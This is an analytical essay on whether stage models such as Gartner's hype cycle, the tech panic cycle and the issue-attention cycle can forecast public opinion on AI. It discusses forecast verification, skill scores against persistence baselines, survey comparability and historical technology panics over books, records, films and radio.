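# Can stage models of technology sentiment forecast public opinion on AI?

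## What stage models claim, and what it takes to forecast opinion

In a stage model of technology sentiment, attitudes to a new technology pass through set phases in a set order. Writers on business and politics have proposed such models since at least the 1970s, and commentators have recently applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). The models are attractive largely because, if feeling about AI follows a known path, anyone who can locate the present on that path can predict what comes next, and a legislator can decide whether to act now or wait. Grady and Castro (2023) applied this reasoning in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. They expected the panic about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) to subside as earlier panics had, and they wanted policymakers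 to put new rules for generative AI on hold until then.

The best-known stage model is the hype cycle, from the research and advisory firm Gartner. It has five phases, in which expectations of a technology climb to a peak, drop into a trough and recover to a plateau. Grady and Castro's tech panic cycle has four stages, in which fear of a technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. The issue-attention cycle, which Anthony Downs set out in 1972 with ecology as his example, has five stages, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would cost and gradually loses interest. Other scholars doubt that opinion has stages and think it changes with events, trust and government policy.

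### Four quantities under one name

People who argue about "sentiment" often mean different things by it. Expectations are what investors, firms and the press believe a technology will soon deliver. Sentiment in the narrow sense is how positive or negative people feel about the technology, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Policy support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a given law or rule.

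These need not move together. Suppose a country allows companies to deliver parcels by drone, and the following (invented) figures come in over two years.

| Quantity | Measure | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Yearly deliveries that analysts forecast for 2035 | 900 million | 300 million |
| Sentiment | Adults who feel more positive than negative about the drones | 31% | 44% |
| Salience | Adults who name drones among the country's top issues | 6% | 1% |
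| Policy support | Adults who favour a ban on night flights | 58% | 71% |

Batteries turned out to cost too much, so analysts cut their forecasts. People who had received a parcel or two warmed to the service, and most of them stopped thinking about it. These changes could be read as support for any of the three stage models, since expectations collapsed, fear eased and attention drifted away. But people also wanted to sleep, and much of the demand for regulation remained despite the calm.

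The models differ in which of these quantities they describe. Gartner says the vertical axis of its curve "measures expectations", so a poll of the general public can neither confirm nor refute it. Grady and Castro write about fear, which comes closest to sentiment, although much of their historical evidence consists of newspaper headlines and speeches by worried musicians and authors. Downs wrote about attention, which is salience. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs was vague about the government's part, leaving it unclear whether the public realises the costs of progress before or after a law has passed.

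Research on AI also shows a gap between sentiment and policy support. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) treat general attitudes and views on regulation as separate themes. They found mixed evidence about whether people were becoming more positive or more negative about AI, but general support for managing it carefully and regulating it. They also warn against inferring behaviour from attitudes, because a person who supports some use of AI may not intend to use it.

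### What turns a stage model into a forecast

A stage model becomes a forecast only when someone uses it to state, before the data arrive, the current stage, the direction opinion will move next and a date. An example is "Negative feeling about drones is at its peak this spring, and the share of adults who feel negative will be at least five points lower by the end of next year", which a survey next December could show to be false. Without a date, no survey could show it to be false, because the fall could still come later, even in ten years' time. Without the current stage, the model doesn't predict a direction, because its curve both rises and falls.

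Meteorologists have thought about how to check forecasts for longer than other professional forecasters. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its outcome is known.

The published models are incomplete by this standard, in different ways. In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the "rising panic" stage and predicted a peak followed by a decline. They called the trajectory predictable but gave no date, and their historical cases don't supply one, because the same four stages take more than four centuries for printed books and about seventy years for recorded sound. In the passage that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints, Downs held that the stages almost always come in the same order but may vary in length. Gartner comes closest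 to a timetable, estimating that an innovation often needs three to five years to travel the curve, but it adds that some drop off along the way.

Downs's account is also unclear about which issues the model covers. Peters and Hogwood noticed that he applied the cycle to "most key domestic problems" on one page and conceded a few pages later that not all major social problems go through it. When an issue stays prominent for decades, a defender can therefore always reply that the model was never meant to cover it.

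### Retrofitting

When a model's timing and scope are loose, it is easy to retrofit its stages to a trend that is already known. Suppose the share of adults worried about some technology goes from 30 percent to 45, 41 and then 44. One analyst concludes that panic peaked at 45 and is now deflating. The small rise at the end fits this reading because Grady and Castro allow for "micropanics" during the decline. Another analyst concludes that panic has only paused and has yet to peak. If the next reading is 52, the first analyst can say that a new version of the product has started a fresh cycle, which the model also allows. If it is 36, the second can decide that the peak was 45 after all. Either way, both analysts can assign a stage to every point without having predicted anything.

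Hindsight also helps by supplying context, as the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) observed in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Someone who "predicts" a past trend already knows about the wars, crashes and fashions that went along with it, so the exercise tests the person's explanations more than any ability to predict. Fitting a curve by sight adds a risk of subjective bias. The WMO group recommends looking at forecasts and observations side by side, but warns that the method is very prone to this bias.

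A history fitted to stages after the fact can still be useful. Stages can be a fair way to tell the story of the phonograph, and that story may lead to a hypothesis about the next machine. The hypothesis then has to be tested against data its author has not seen.

### The persistence forecast and the skill score

A forecast can also be accurate without showing that the model behind it is good. If an opinion barely changes from year to year, almost any cautious guess will be close. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a baseline that requires no insight. The simplest is the persistence forecast, the prediction that the next reading will equal the last one.

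The comparison yields a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model error ÷ baseline error)

The formula is a special case of a more general one in the American Meteorological Society's glossary, which divides the model's accuracy minus the baseline's by a perfect forecast's accuracy minus the baseline's. When accuracy is measured by the size of the error, a perfect forecast scores zero and the general formula reduces to the one above. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) describes the result as the proportion of the gain available from perfect foresight that the model achieved. The next two lines give an invented example.

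- Worry stands at 40% and the next survey finds 46%, so the persistence forecast (40%) misses by 6 points.
- A model that predicted 43% misses by 3 points, and its skill is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the model did no better than repeating the last number, and a negative score means it did worse. If the analyst had predicted 34%, expecting fear to fade, the error would have been 12 points and the skill score 1 − 12/6 = −1.

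In practice analysts average the errors over many forecasts before dividing. They need to, because skill scores are unstable in small samples, as the WMO group cautions. This problem affects the series on AI from the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation that asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. A persistence forecast of the concerned share would have missed by 14 points in 2023 and by one or two points every other time, so one survey accounts for 14 of the 19 points of error in the whole series. A stage model's score on these data would depend almost entirely on whether its user had predicted the 2023 jump.

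This is also why a forecast should not be judged only by its average score. The WMO group distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value to someone making a decision. Its example of high quality and low value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Persistence forecasts are often like this, and they can never predict a turn in opinion. Stage models do predict turns, which a legislator would want to know about, so a model that predicted them slightly too early might still be useful despite a mediocre score.

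Still, persistence and similar simple rules are hard to beat. The Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments in which social scientists made monthly forecasts of American trends such as life satisfaction, party support, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first, which began in May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast a year ahead. The benchmarks were the historical average, a random walk (the series drifts from its latest value by changes like those of the past) and a straight-line extrapolation. On average, the scientists were reliably better than all three on one trend out of twelve. In the second tournament, six months later, with fresh data and 120 teams, they were reliably better on five. The pandemic made the period hard to forecast, but the benchmarks covered the same months. The teams that did better tended to know the subject, rely on past data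 and use simpler models.

### What counts as a trend in opinion

All of this assumes that the readings are comparable, but two surveys can differ for reasons unrelated to opinion. One is the wording of the question. In January 2003, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question mentioned thousands of American casualties. Pew measures the effect of wording by giving each version to a random half of the sample, so that any significant difference must come from the words. The order of questions matters too. In a December 2008 poll, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country if Pew had just asked them about President Bush, and 78% if it had not. That ten-point difference would be a large movement in most opinion trends, yet it reflected no change of opinion. Pew's move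 from telephone interviews to an online panel also disrupted some of its long series, especially those on sensitive subjects and those where people on the phone had volunteered answers such as "neither".

The people who answer must also be comparable. The safest way to achieve this is a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from the population so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give badly wrong results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an Our World in Data article, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. An opt-in series could still show a true trend if its bias stayed constant, but nobody can be sure that it does, because volunteers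 come and go.

Good time series of public opinion on AI are scarce. In a database of studies published up to 2023, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys whose sampling they could classify used probability samples. They knew of no dedicated long-running tracker in the United States, although Pew had by then asked its question four times. Germany had better data, from a monthly survey of a thousand people between 2020 and 2024.

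Even a good sample has sampling error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a panel of 1,330 adults, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points after weighting. The margin on the difference between two such surveys is nearly five points, so a two-point dip after a peak is not evidence that a new stage has begun.

The answer options need as much care as the question. The questionnaire from the Pew Research Center (2026) lets people choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited", and in 2026 more than a third chose the middle option. Roser found that 9% chose the positive answer in both Pew's survey and the one behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people to choose between more harm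 and more good. The questions also differ in substance, so the 25-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of a middle option. Only a split sample could measure that effect. The gap does show that one pollster's series can't be joined to another's.

Leaving the middle group out of a summary can mislead just as badly. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by two to one, but the largest group, at 43%, thought that risks and benefits were equal. The middle group also matters for forecasting. The concerned share can fall by ten points because people have moved to "equally concerned and excited", without anyone becoming enthusiastic. A forecast that "fear will fade" should specify in advance whether such a shift would count.

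## The view that expectations overshoot, collapse and recover

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, in her first year as an analyst at Gartner. She had noticed that interest in a new technology rose with press coverage and then fell, often until the technology seemed to have vanished, and that the technology started to reappear a year or two later. Mark Raskino, a colleague who wrote a book on the hype cycle with her, gave this account in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. The curve became famous after another Gartner analyst, Alexander Drobik, used it in 1999 to forecast the dotcom bust, though one correct forecast doesn't validate a model.

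Gartner sells the hype cycle to companies that have to decide when to buy a technology. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) advised these companies not to buy a technology just because everyone is talking about it, or dismiss one just because it has fallen short of expectations. This is sensible advice even if the curve is only roughly right. Linden and Fenn also made a bolder claim, that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They reasoned that the people reacting to technologies stay the same even though the technologies differ.

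### The phases and their signs

Linden and Fenn tied each phase to signs an outsider could check, such as funding rounds, the tone of the press and the share of potential buyers who had adopted the technology.

| Phase | Products and money | Press | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | Laboratory prototypes, perhaps some early venture capital | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity | None |
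| Peak of inflated expectations | Expensive first-generation products, many start-ups, early investors looking to sell | Mass coverage, then the first negative stories | A few bold companies run pilots |
| Trough of disillusionment | Suppliers merge or fail, and later investors can buy in cheaply | Interest wanes, apart from cautionary tales | Under 5% of the target audience |
| Slope of enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products, better support | Sometimes a second, smaller burst of hype | Rises towards 30% |
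| Plateau of productivity | Products that work out of the box | Eventually only specialist magazines | About 30% and growing fast |

These signs are the model's best feature, because anyone can look for them without asking Gartner. They have to be read together, though. Press coverage, for instance, falls in the trough and again after the plateau, when the technology has become too ordinary to write about. Only the adoption figures show whether the technology has failed or succeeded.

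### Excitement first, capability later

Raskino breaks the curve into two parts. One is a fad, a wave of social excitement that rises and fades. The other is actual use, which starts slowly with early adopters, speeds up and then levels off. Linden and Fenn had explained the curve in much the same way. In their account, media speculation produces the first rise, while better performance and growing adoption produce the second. The invented figures below simplify this by treating expectations as the sum of the two parts.

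| Years since trigger | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5 | 40 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Proven value | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Expectations | 5 | 42 | 75 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 50 |

The trough comes in year 8, when the excitement has nearly gone and the technology hasn't yet proved valuable enough to make up for the loss. If the proven value had arrived four years sooner, expectations would have peaked at 90, slid to 50 and stayed there, with no trough. If it had never arrived, they would have fallen to zero. The excitement is the same in all three cases, so even if people always react to novelty in the same way, a forecaster who predicts a recovery is predicting how the technology will develop.

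Linden and Fenn knew that many technologies would not follow the standard path. Instant messaging and text messaging matured without a peak or a trough. "Phoenix" technologies, which they said included AI, cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts", such as interactive television, basically work but attract too few users, so they stay in the trough for years. Others become obsolete before the plateau or are absorbed into other products. These exceptions cover almost anything that could happen to a technology, and in 2003 nobody could have told a ghost from a slow success except by waiting.

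### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner plots each technology as a dot on the curve. Raskino said the firm judges people's confidence in a technology from stock market activity, press mentions and client enquiries. Analysts then agree on a position. According to Linden and Fenn, analysts rely mainly on the amount of hype early on, when nobody knows much about a technology's performance, and more on performance and adoption later. A dot's position therefore mostly reflects how much people are talking about a technology early on and how many companies use it later.

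The vertical axis has also changed since 2003, when it showed visibility. Gartner's analysts later decided that visibility was only a symptom and relabelled the axis "expectations", by which Raskino means people's belief in the innovation's future value. Expectations are a better concept but harder to measure, since press mentions and share prices are only symptoms of them.

Linden and Fenn also gave each technology its own scale, so an obscure networking technique at its peak could attract less attention than a famous product well short of its own. They allowed one technology to occupy two positions at once. In 2003, they suggested that speech recognition might be on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. This detail is useful to a company buying call-centre software, but it means that a technology as broad as AI may not have a single position.

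Gartner's analysts also follow a rule that a technology's dot should not move backwards on the chart, although they have sometimes broken it. The rule spares them from telling clients that last year's chart was wrong. Because of it, a series of old charts will tend to show technologies passing through the phases in order even if expectations did not, so the charts are poor evidence that expectations follow that order.

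### What "time to plateau" means

The analysts estimate how long each technology will take to reach the plateau. The charts show this estimate as a band, such as two to five years or more than ten, or use a symbol for technologies that the analysts expect to become obsolete first. Raskino described the plateau as the point where people understand an innovation well, expectations have levelled off and most of the risk has gone. Linden and Fenn wrote that it typically begins when about 30 percent of the target audience has adopted the technology. That makes the estimate testable as a forecast of adoption, but not of opinion, because a product could reach 30 percent adoption on the predicted date even if most people disliked it.

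Gartner's figures for the whole cycle are much further apart. The estimate of three to five years comes from a standard note that accompanies both Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) and the Chinese version of its AI chart, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), so it is not specific to any field. Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last anywhere from ten to thirty years. Linden and Fenn's figures overlap with both. They give two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for "long-fuse" technologies. They put AI in the slowest group, partly because people's science-fiction fascination with it far exceeded what it could do.

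Some of the gap probably comes from counting from different starting points. Raskino's example of a long cycle was customer relationship management, the software and methods companies use to keep track of customers. He dated its first appearance to the 1980s and its exit from the cycle to about 2005, a span of roughly twenty years. But he also placed its first real application in the 1990s, and counting from then gives fifteen years at most.

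Whatever the reason, the gap between the two estimates removes most of the model's value as a timetable. Suppose a technology has its trigger in 2030. It would reach the plateau between 2033 and 2035 on the short estimate, and between 2040 and 2060 on the long one. If expectations are still depressed in 2037, the short estimate has been wrong for two years, but the long one still fits. Someone who had not chosen between them in 2030 could claim to have been right either way.

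Raskino said that about 40 percent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau and that the rest get stuck along the way. By that count, a forecaster who predicted a recovery for every technology on the chart would be wrong more often than right. Most of the examples that come to mind, such as the internet, are technologies that reached the plateau.

### Why shared expectations rise and collapse

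Gartner's explanation of the pattern doesn't go far beyond human nature, but researchers who study innovation have a more detailed one. They argue that in a technology's early years there is hardly any evidence of how well it works, so investors and managers act on what they expect it to do. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) describe how, when many people share an expectation, each can treat the others' belief as a fact about the world and a reason to join in. The shared belief then coordinates companies, funders and officials who may have little else in common.

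Hydrogen cars show how inflated expectations can be useful. Carmakers have little reason to build them before there are filling stations, and nobody wants to build filling stations before there are cars. Hype can break this kind of deadlock. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde found that enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells set off real competition to innovate, but also competition to make the biggest promises. Those promises attract money and attention, but funders also judge the results against them.

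Expectations can then fall for several reasons. Shi and Herniman, drawing on earlier work by the sociologist Kornelia Konrad, list project results that contradict the promises, changing hopes for a competing technology, and movements in financial markets. Once backers start to leave, projects that might have delivered on the promises lose their funding, which gives the remaining backers a reason to leave too. A market slump can start this process even when the technology is doing well, so the date of a collapse may depend on events unrelated to the curve.

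The mechanism explains the rise and fall better than the recovery. Funders who have left don't return unless someone kept working on the technology and produced results. How well a field survives seems to depend on whether disappointment spreads from particular projects to the whole idea. A failed trial may end hopes for one treatment but leave belief in gene therapy intact, or it may discredit the entire field. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied gene therapy, internet telephony and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that the patterns "vary a lot", and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted.

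A simulation can show whether causes of this kind could produce the full curve. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, links what a technology can do, what people expect of it, how much the media amplify those expectations and how many people adopt it. In preliminary runs, feedback among these four factors produced an overshoot, a temporary slowdown after disappointment and a later recovery, without the hype cycle being imposed on the model. The depth and timing of the slump depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how slowly people revised their expectations and how fast the technology improved. Anyone forecasting a particular slump would need to know those three quantities in advance, and the simulation has not yet been calibrated on industry data.

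### Frenzy, crash and regulation

The economist Carlota Perez describes a similar pattern on a far larger scale in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five clusters of technology since the 1770s: mechanised industry, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and information technology. Each takes around half a century to work through the economy. In the first part of that period, investors pour money into the new industries until a frenzy sets in and share prices no longer reflect profits. A crash and a recession follow, and during the recession governments rewrite the rules for finance and industry. In the second part, the technology spreads widely under steadier management.

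In Perez's account, the overshoot does some good. Investors in the British railway mania of the 1840s lost heavily, but the country kept the railways. The crash also makes regulation more politically feasible, because it weakens financiers and leaves many people wanting protection. The classic example is the American banking and securities laws that followed the crash of 1929. But Perez allows that governments may handle the turning point badly, so good regulation isn't guaranteed.

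Perez's sequence is hard to reconcile with Grady and Castro's advice to wait. If she is right, demand for rules should be strongest just after expectations collapse, when enthusiasts have lost their money and much of their influence.

But five revolutions are a small sample, and the fifth isn't finished. In the fifth, the dotcom crash of 2000 should have led to reform and then a long period of broad growth, according to the model, but another bubble followed and burst in 2008. Perez later described the two bubbles as halves of a single event. She may be right, but if a turning point can last eight years or more, a government can't use the sequence to predict when one will come.

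### From investors to the public

None of these writers set out to predict opinion polls. Using their work to do so assumes, among other things, that the public follows the same news as investors at about the same time. Shi and Herniman warn that the hype cycle's measure of expectations generalises poorly from one group to another. They also cite earlier research suggesting that early adopters pay more attention to technical publications, while late adopters follow the mainstream media. The public's expectations could therefore peak well after investors' expectations do, but nobody has established how long after.

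A more doubtful assumption is that people who expect a lot of a technology feel good about it. Gartner's axis concerns value, which for a company deciding whether to buy means the return on the purchase. A payroll clerk who is sure that software will do her job within two years has higher expectations of it than a sceptical investor, but much less reason to be pleased. If enough people are in her position, worry will be greatest when expectations are highest and will ease in the trough.

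Disappointment also affects the public differently from companies and investors. A company that bought a failed product has lost money, but most citizens bought nothing and may only stop thinking about it. Disappointed investors can sell, and market sentiment then reflects only those who stayed. A probability sample of the general population still includes people who had a bad experience and people who never wanted the technology, so there is less reason to expect the average to recover. The plateau begins at adoption by about 30 percent of a target audience, so a technology could reach it while most of the country still disliked the technology.

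If the public behaved like investors, positive sentiment would rise quickly after the trigger, drop after some well-publicised failures, and then climb slowly as people found uses for the technology, settling somewhere between the trough and the peak. If high expectations frighten people, worry would follow that curve instead, so the two assumptions lead to opposite predictions for the same poll. The poll question also matters, because asking whether people expect a technology to benefit them in the next five years comes closer to Gartner's axis than asking whether they are concerned or excited.

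Forecasting policy support would require another assumption about how disillusionment affects it. Disillusioned people might want stricter rules because the products keep failing, or they might lose interest in rules because the technology no longer seems powerful enough to need them.

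## The view that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades

Gartner's curve follows the hopes of buyers and investors. In 2015 Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn drew a similar curve for fear, which they called the privacy panic cycle. They worked at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank that includes the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF presented the model as a corollary to the hype cycle. It argued that most people have learned to discount marketing talk but don't discount privacy warnings in the same way. In its view, these warnings routinely turn out to be wrong, but people soon forget this, so the next invention causes the same alarm.

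### The four stages

Castro and McQuinn's model covered only fears about privacy. In 2023 Grady and Castro extended it to fears of every kind and renamed it the tech panic cycle. They kept its four stages and the three turning points between them.

| Stage | What happens | Who drives it | Turning point at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting Beginnings | Few people know the technology, and fear is low | Inventors and experts, until critics notice it | Point of panic: the critics' warnings catch on |
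| Rising Panic | The warnings spread and grow more extreme | Campaigners, journalists, politicians, threatened industries | Height of hysteria: fear peaks |
| Deflating Fears | People use the technology and don't find the harms they expected | Ordinary users | Point of practicality: the technology is part of normal life |
| Moving On | Most people have stopped worrying | Critics, who turn to something newer | None |

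According to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), alarm over privacy starts with "privacy fundamentalists", a term from the privacy researcher Alan Westin. Grady and Castro also blame industries that stand to lose business, elites who dislike seeing the public do what only they could do before, and campaigners who need donations.

In this model, familiarity reduces fear. Before people have used a technology, they can't check claims about it, so they tend to believe the worst ones. Once they have it at home, they see what it is good for and notice that the predicted harm hasn't happened to them. Journalists then lose the audience for frightening stories. If this is right, fear should start to fall when ordinary people begin using the technology, and users should be less afraid than non-users. Surveys could test both predictions.

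The cycle is harder to believe as a general rule given ITIF's other main claim, a warning that panic keeps people from adopting good products. ITIF's example was Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. Seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns, and Google had discontinued it by the time the report came out. If fear keeps people from trying a technology, they never become familiar with it, and the third stage doesn't arrive. The cycle therefore describes, at most, technologies that people keep using despite the panic.

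### Books, records and films

Grady and Castro illustrate the stages with three older technologies for making or copying creative work. For printed books, the first stage lasted centuries. A fifteenth-century abbot, Johannes Trithemius, complained that printing would weaken the zeal of scribes, but books were too rare for many people to care. In the nineteenth century, press output rose from 480 pages an hour to 90,000, and prices collapsed. Grady and Castro put the point of panic at about 1817, when the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge lamented the effect of so many books on literature. They put the height of hysteria in the last decades of the century, when newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders. By 1952 a Vancouver newspaper was instead worried that a third of British children couldn't read, and it suspected that films, radio and television were the cause.

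Much of the fear of recorded sound came from musicians. The composer John Philip Sousa attacked "mechanical music" in 1906, and in the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz, which records had helped to spread, for delinquency and murder. In 1942 the American musicians' union forbade its members to make recordings. A poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. After a Senate hearing, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro read this as the moment when fear deflated, which may be fair for the general public. But the musicians feared for their incomes and stopped fighting when they got a share of the money, so the case is at least as clear an example of a dispute ending in a bargain as of people getting used to records.

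Films fit this pattern least well. Grady and Castro date the height of hysteria to the 1920s and describe how governments and censors responded. The British Board of Film Censors, founded in 1913, began with two rules, against nudity and against portraying Christ. By 1926 it had seven, covering subjects such as crime and sex. In the United States, the studios themselves adopted the Motion Picture Production Code, which required films to promote good behaviour and respect the state, and kept it until 1968. The British board outlasted the code, and during a panic in the 1980s about violent films on video cassette, Parliament made it illegal to supply a video that the board had not approved.

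These controls make it hard to tell why the fear declined. Grady and Castro quote Herbert Samuel, who as Home Secretary in 1916 blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, when he held the office again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro take his change of mind as a sign that the early fears had been exaggerated. He may also have been reassured because the censors had spent the years in between removing what worried him. The two explanations can't be separated without a country that had cinemas but no censors.

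One case in the privacy version is the Kodak of 1888, the first camera that ordinary people could carry around. At a talk reported by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the lawyer Stewart Baker traced lawmaking by "privacy panic" back to Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice who disliked that anyone with 25 dollars could buy a Kodak and photograph strangers. Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in 1890, and it became a founding text of the privacy movement. Here too, people stopped fearing the technology, but the legal idea it prompted remains.

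Grady and Castro answer some of this criticism by saying that some concerns are valid, that Sousa had a reasonable point about composers' rights in their work, and that age ratings for films still have merit. They also concede that a harm may have failed to appear because society and markets adapted to prevent it. Castro made a similar concession at the launch of the 2015 report, when he said that privacy advocates have an important role in identifying harm to consumers but should concentrate on harms that have happened.

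These concessions are sensible, but they weaken the argument considerably. If people adapted in time to prevent a harm, some of them probably did so because others had raised the alarm. The absence of the harm is then poor evidence that the alarm was unnecessary.

### What the surveys can support

The historical cases rest largely on quotations, which can't show how many people were afraid. ITIF also had two kinds of numbers. One was a count of press articles about privacy and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small tags that a scanner can identify by radio. This count measures attention rather than fear. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015), a set of slides for the launch, charts it from 2000 to 2015.

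The other kind came from a 2016 Pew survey in which people judged six scenarios where they would trade personal information for some benefit. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* pointed out that the most acceptable scenarios involved older technologies, such as workplace cameras and shop loyalty cards, while the least acceptable involved newer ones, such as smart thermostats and insurers' car-monitoring devices. ITIF then compared two of Pew's results with earlier surveys.

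| Technology | Earlier survey | Pew, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras to catch theft at work | 15% agreed with their use, 43% disagreed (2005) | 54% found them acceptable, 24% did not |
| Loyalty cards | 52% worried about how much information supermarkets collected (2004) | 32% found the bargain unacceptable |

ITIF warned that the surveys used different methods. The questions on loyalty cards differ so much that comparing the answers shows nothing, because a person can worry about the data a supermarket collects and still take the discount. The change on cameras is large enough that some of it may be real, but nobody can say how much from two surveys with different designs.

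The ranking by age has a different weakness. Thermostats and car monitors are newer than workplace cameras, but they also collect information in the home and the car, where people may object to it more. A single survey can't show whether the concern comes from the technology's newness or from where it is used. ITIF did make a testable prediction, that concern about the newer technologies would fall if Pew repeated the survey "in a few years". Asking the same questions again would be a much better test than adding another old quotation.

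### Technopanics, and why they might pass

Three years before the privacy report, Adam Thierer of George Mason University's Mercatus Center tried to explain where such fears come from. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2012) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. In his view, an effort to demonise the technology and then control it distinguishes a true panic. The main tool is threat inflation, a term from foreign policy studies for elites making a danger sound larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would.

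Thierer's account of the rise is persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to lie. In his example of violent video games, taken from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, agencies are more likely to fund research into a problem than research that may find none. The press reports the most worrying results because anxious readers want them. Politicians get to look concerned about children, which appeals to religious voters on the right and pacifists on the left. Each group then treats the others' interest as a sign that the danger is real. Research on the "third-person effect" adds that people tend to think a film or game will affect others more than it affects them, so they can favour a ban without feeling at risk themselves.

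Thierer was much less sure why panics end. He guessed technology may change so fast that the conditions for a panic break up, a new fear may crowd out the old one, the media and elites may get bored, or people may adjust. Only the last matches ITIF's explanation, that fear fades with familiarity. Thierer wrote that all of these explanations were "ripe for future study". He suspected that panics were becoming shorter and milder, but allowed that some do not pass quickly.

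Thierer's discussion of Gmail is typical of the evidence for adjustment. In 2004 privacy advocates campaigned against Google's plan to show ads matched to the contents of emails. By October 2011 nearly 260 million people used Gmail, and Thierer concluded that they had adapted their expectations of privacy. They may have, but the number of users measures only how widely the service was adopted.

The word "panic" is also a problem. If a fear counts as a panic only when it is exaggerated, then all panics are exaggerated by definition, and we can't infer from them whether the next fear will be. To place a technology in the Rising Panic stage, an analyst has to know already that the danger is small. Thierer saw part of this problem in *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (Technology Liberation Front, 2015), a friendly review in which he objected that Castro and McQuinn never said which privacy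 harms would be serious enough to deserve alarm, and admitted that his own work had the same gap.

### The Sisyphean cycle

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) also describes four steps, but in its model worry about technology as a whole never goes away. The title refers to Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder up a hill forever, because researchers have to start from the bottom with each new invention. Orben, a psychologist, writes mainly about media and children, a narrower subject than ITIF's.

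1. **Panic creation.** As more people take up a technology, some begin to blame it for whatever troubles society at the time. They tend to assume that technology drives social change and that nobody can steer it. In one study Orben cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up for children against an industry, which is easier than dealing with inequality or poor schools. They then ask scientists for the answer. After the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency in 1954, lawmakers restricted the comics, and adolescent aggression remained a problem.
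3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists begin by asking whether the technology harms all children in the same way. Later they learn to ask which children, which content and which direction the effect runs. They have no shared theory to carry these lessons over, so the next group asks the first question again.
4. **No progress, new panic.** The research comes too slowly to guide policy. Then another technology becomes popular, people worry about that one, and the cycle restarts.

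Orben finds that researchers asked nearly the same questions about addiction to radio, comics, television, video games and social media, and says that their findings didn't calm people in any of these cases. In her account, the panic usually ended when a newer technology arrived.

The history of radio fits Orben's version better than ITIF's. Orben expects concern to grow as more people use a technology, while Grady and Castro expect use to reduce it. American households owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, and by 1936 about nine in ten New York homes had one. If familiarity calms people, worry should have been fading by then. But in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston was only one doctor, though, and parents may have been more relaxed.

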